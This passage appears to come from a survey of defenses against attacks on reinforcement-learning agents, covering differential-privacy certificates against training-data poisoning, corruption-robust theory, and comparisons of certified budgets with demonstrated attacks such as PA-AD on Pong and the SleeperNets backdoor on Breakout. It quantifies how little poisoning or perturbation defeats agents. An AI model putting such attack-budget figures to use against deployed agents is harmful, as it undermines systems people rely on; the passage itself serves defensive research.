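Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit the influence of each record through differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data. The defender adds noise to the weight updates, so that changing a few records has little effect on the probability of any training outcome. Suppose r changes can multiply such a probability by at most eᶜ and then add at most δ. If returns lie between 0 and b, then

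expected return with poisoned data ≥ e⁻ᶜ × (expected return with clean data − bδ)

For example, if the expected return with clean data is 80, b = 100, c = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the victim keeps an expected return of at least 48.5 whichever r records the attacker changes.

Unlike COPA, this method works with continuous actions and random environments. Liu and colleagues report that it guarantees at least half the return when up to 7% of the training data is poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. However, the guarantee is relative to the return of a victim trained with noise, and the noise may make the victim worse at its task.

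### Theoretical bounds for corrupted data

Theory on corruption-robust reinforcement learning bounds how far corrupted data can push a learner's return below the best possible. Liu and colleagues describe two assumptions used to prove such bounds. Some bounds require a linear environment, as does the test for reward poisoning described earlier. A neural network would fit this assumption if its earlier layers already supplied the right features and training adjusted only the last layer, much like the partly frozen DQN in the reward-poisoning experiment. Other bounds assume a limit on the distance between what the victim learns and the optimal solution, which training a deep network does not guarantee.

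Even where the assumptions hold, these bounds usually describe only how the loss grows with the amount of corruption. They measure that loss relative to an optimal policy that nobody can compute in practice, so they do not give a minimum attack budget for a particular victim. They can still show which problems are harder. For example, according to COPA, Xuezhou Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that in linear environments a learner limited to recorded data is strictly harder to protect than one that collects its own.

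### Certified and demonstrated budgets on the same task

Pong allows a rough comparison for false observations. PA-AD took an ordinary victim's score from 21 to −21 by changing each pixel by at most 0.0002, on a scale from 0 to 1. A frame has 7,056 pixels, and Kumar and colleagues' one-point game lasts about 100 steps. If the attacker changes every frame once, its total budget over one point is up to

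0.0002 × √(7,056 × 100) = 0.168

Suppose a smoothed victim wins 99% of points without an attack. To guarantee that it still wins half of them against PA-AD, which can use a total budget of 0.168, σ must be at least 0.168/2.33, or 0.072. This means adding noise with a standard deviation of about 18 grey levels to protect against changes of a twentieth of one grey level. At σ = 0.03, the top of the range that suited most victims in CROP, the guarantee ends at a total budget of 0.07, and PA-AD can use 2.4 times as much. Training a victim with heavier noise might close this gap. PA-AD might also do much less damage to a smoothed victim than to the ordinary one it defeated.

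For poisoned training data, the gap in Breakout is far wider. The SleeperNets backdoor reached full success by changing 0.001% of the victim's training steps, which affects about 1% of episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. COPA's one-step vote tolerates about two changes on average, which is one replaced episode in 209,049, or 0.0005%. The attack therefore altered about 2,000 times as large a share of episodes as the certificate covers, or about 200 times if episodes last only 100 steps. The backdoor victim was a single PPO agent that collected its own data, so the attack might need to alter even more episodes to defeat a vote.

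Kumar and colleagues compared the two kinds of budget on the same victims. Their smoothed agents withstood an adapted attack much better than the certificate guaranteed. The attack chose each change by averaging its effect over 128 random draws of noise, but the victim acted on a single draw that the attacker could not predict. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantee was too low or the attack too weak.
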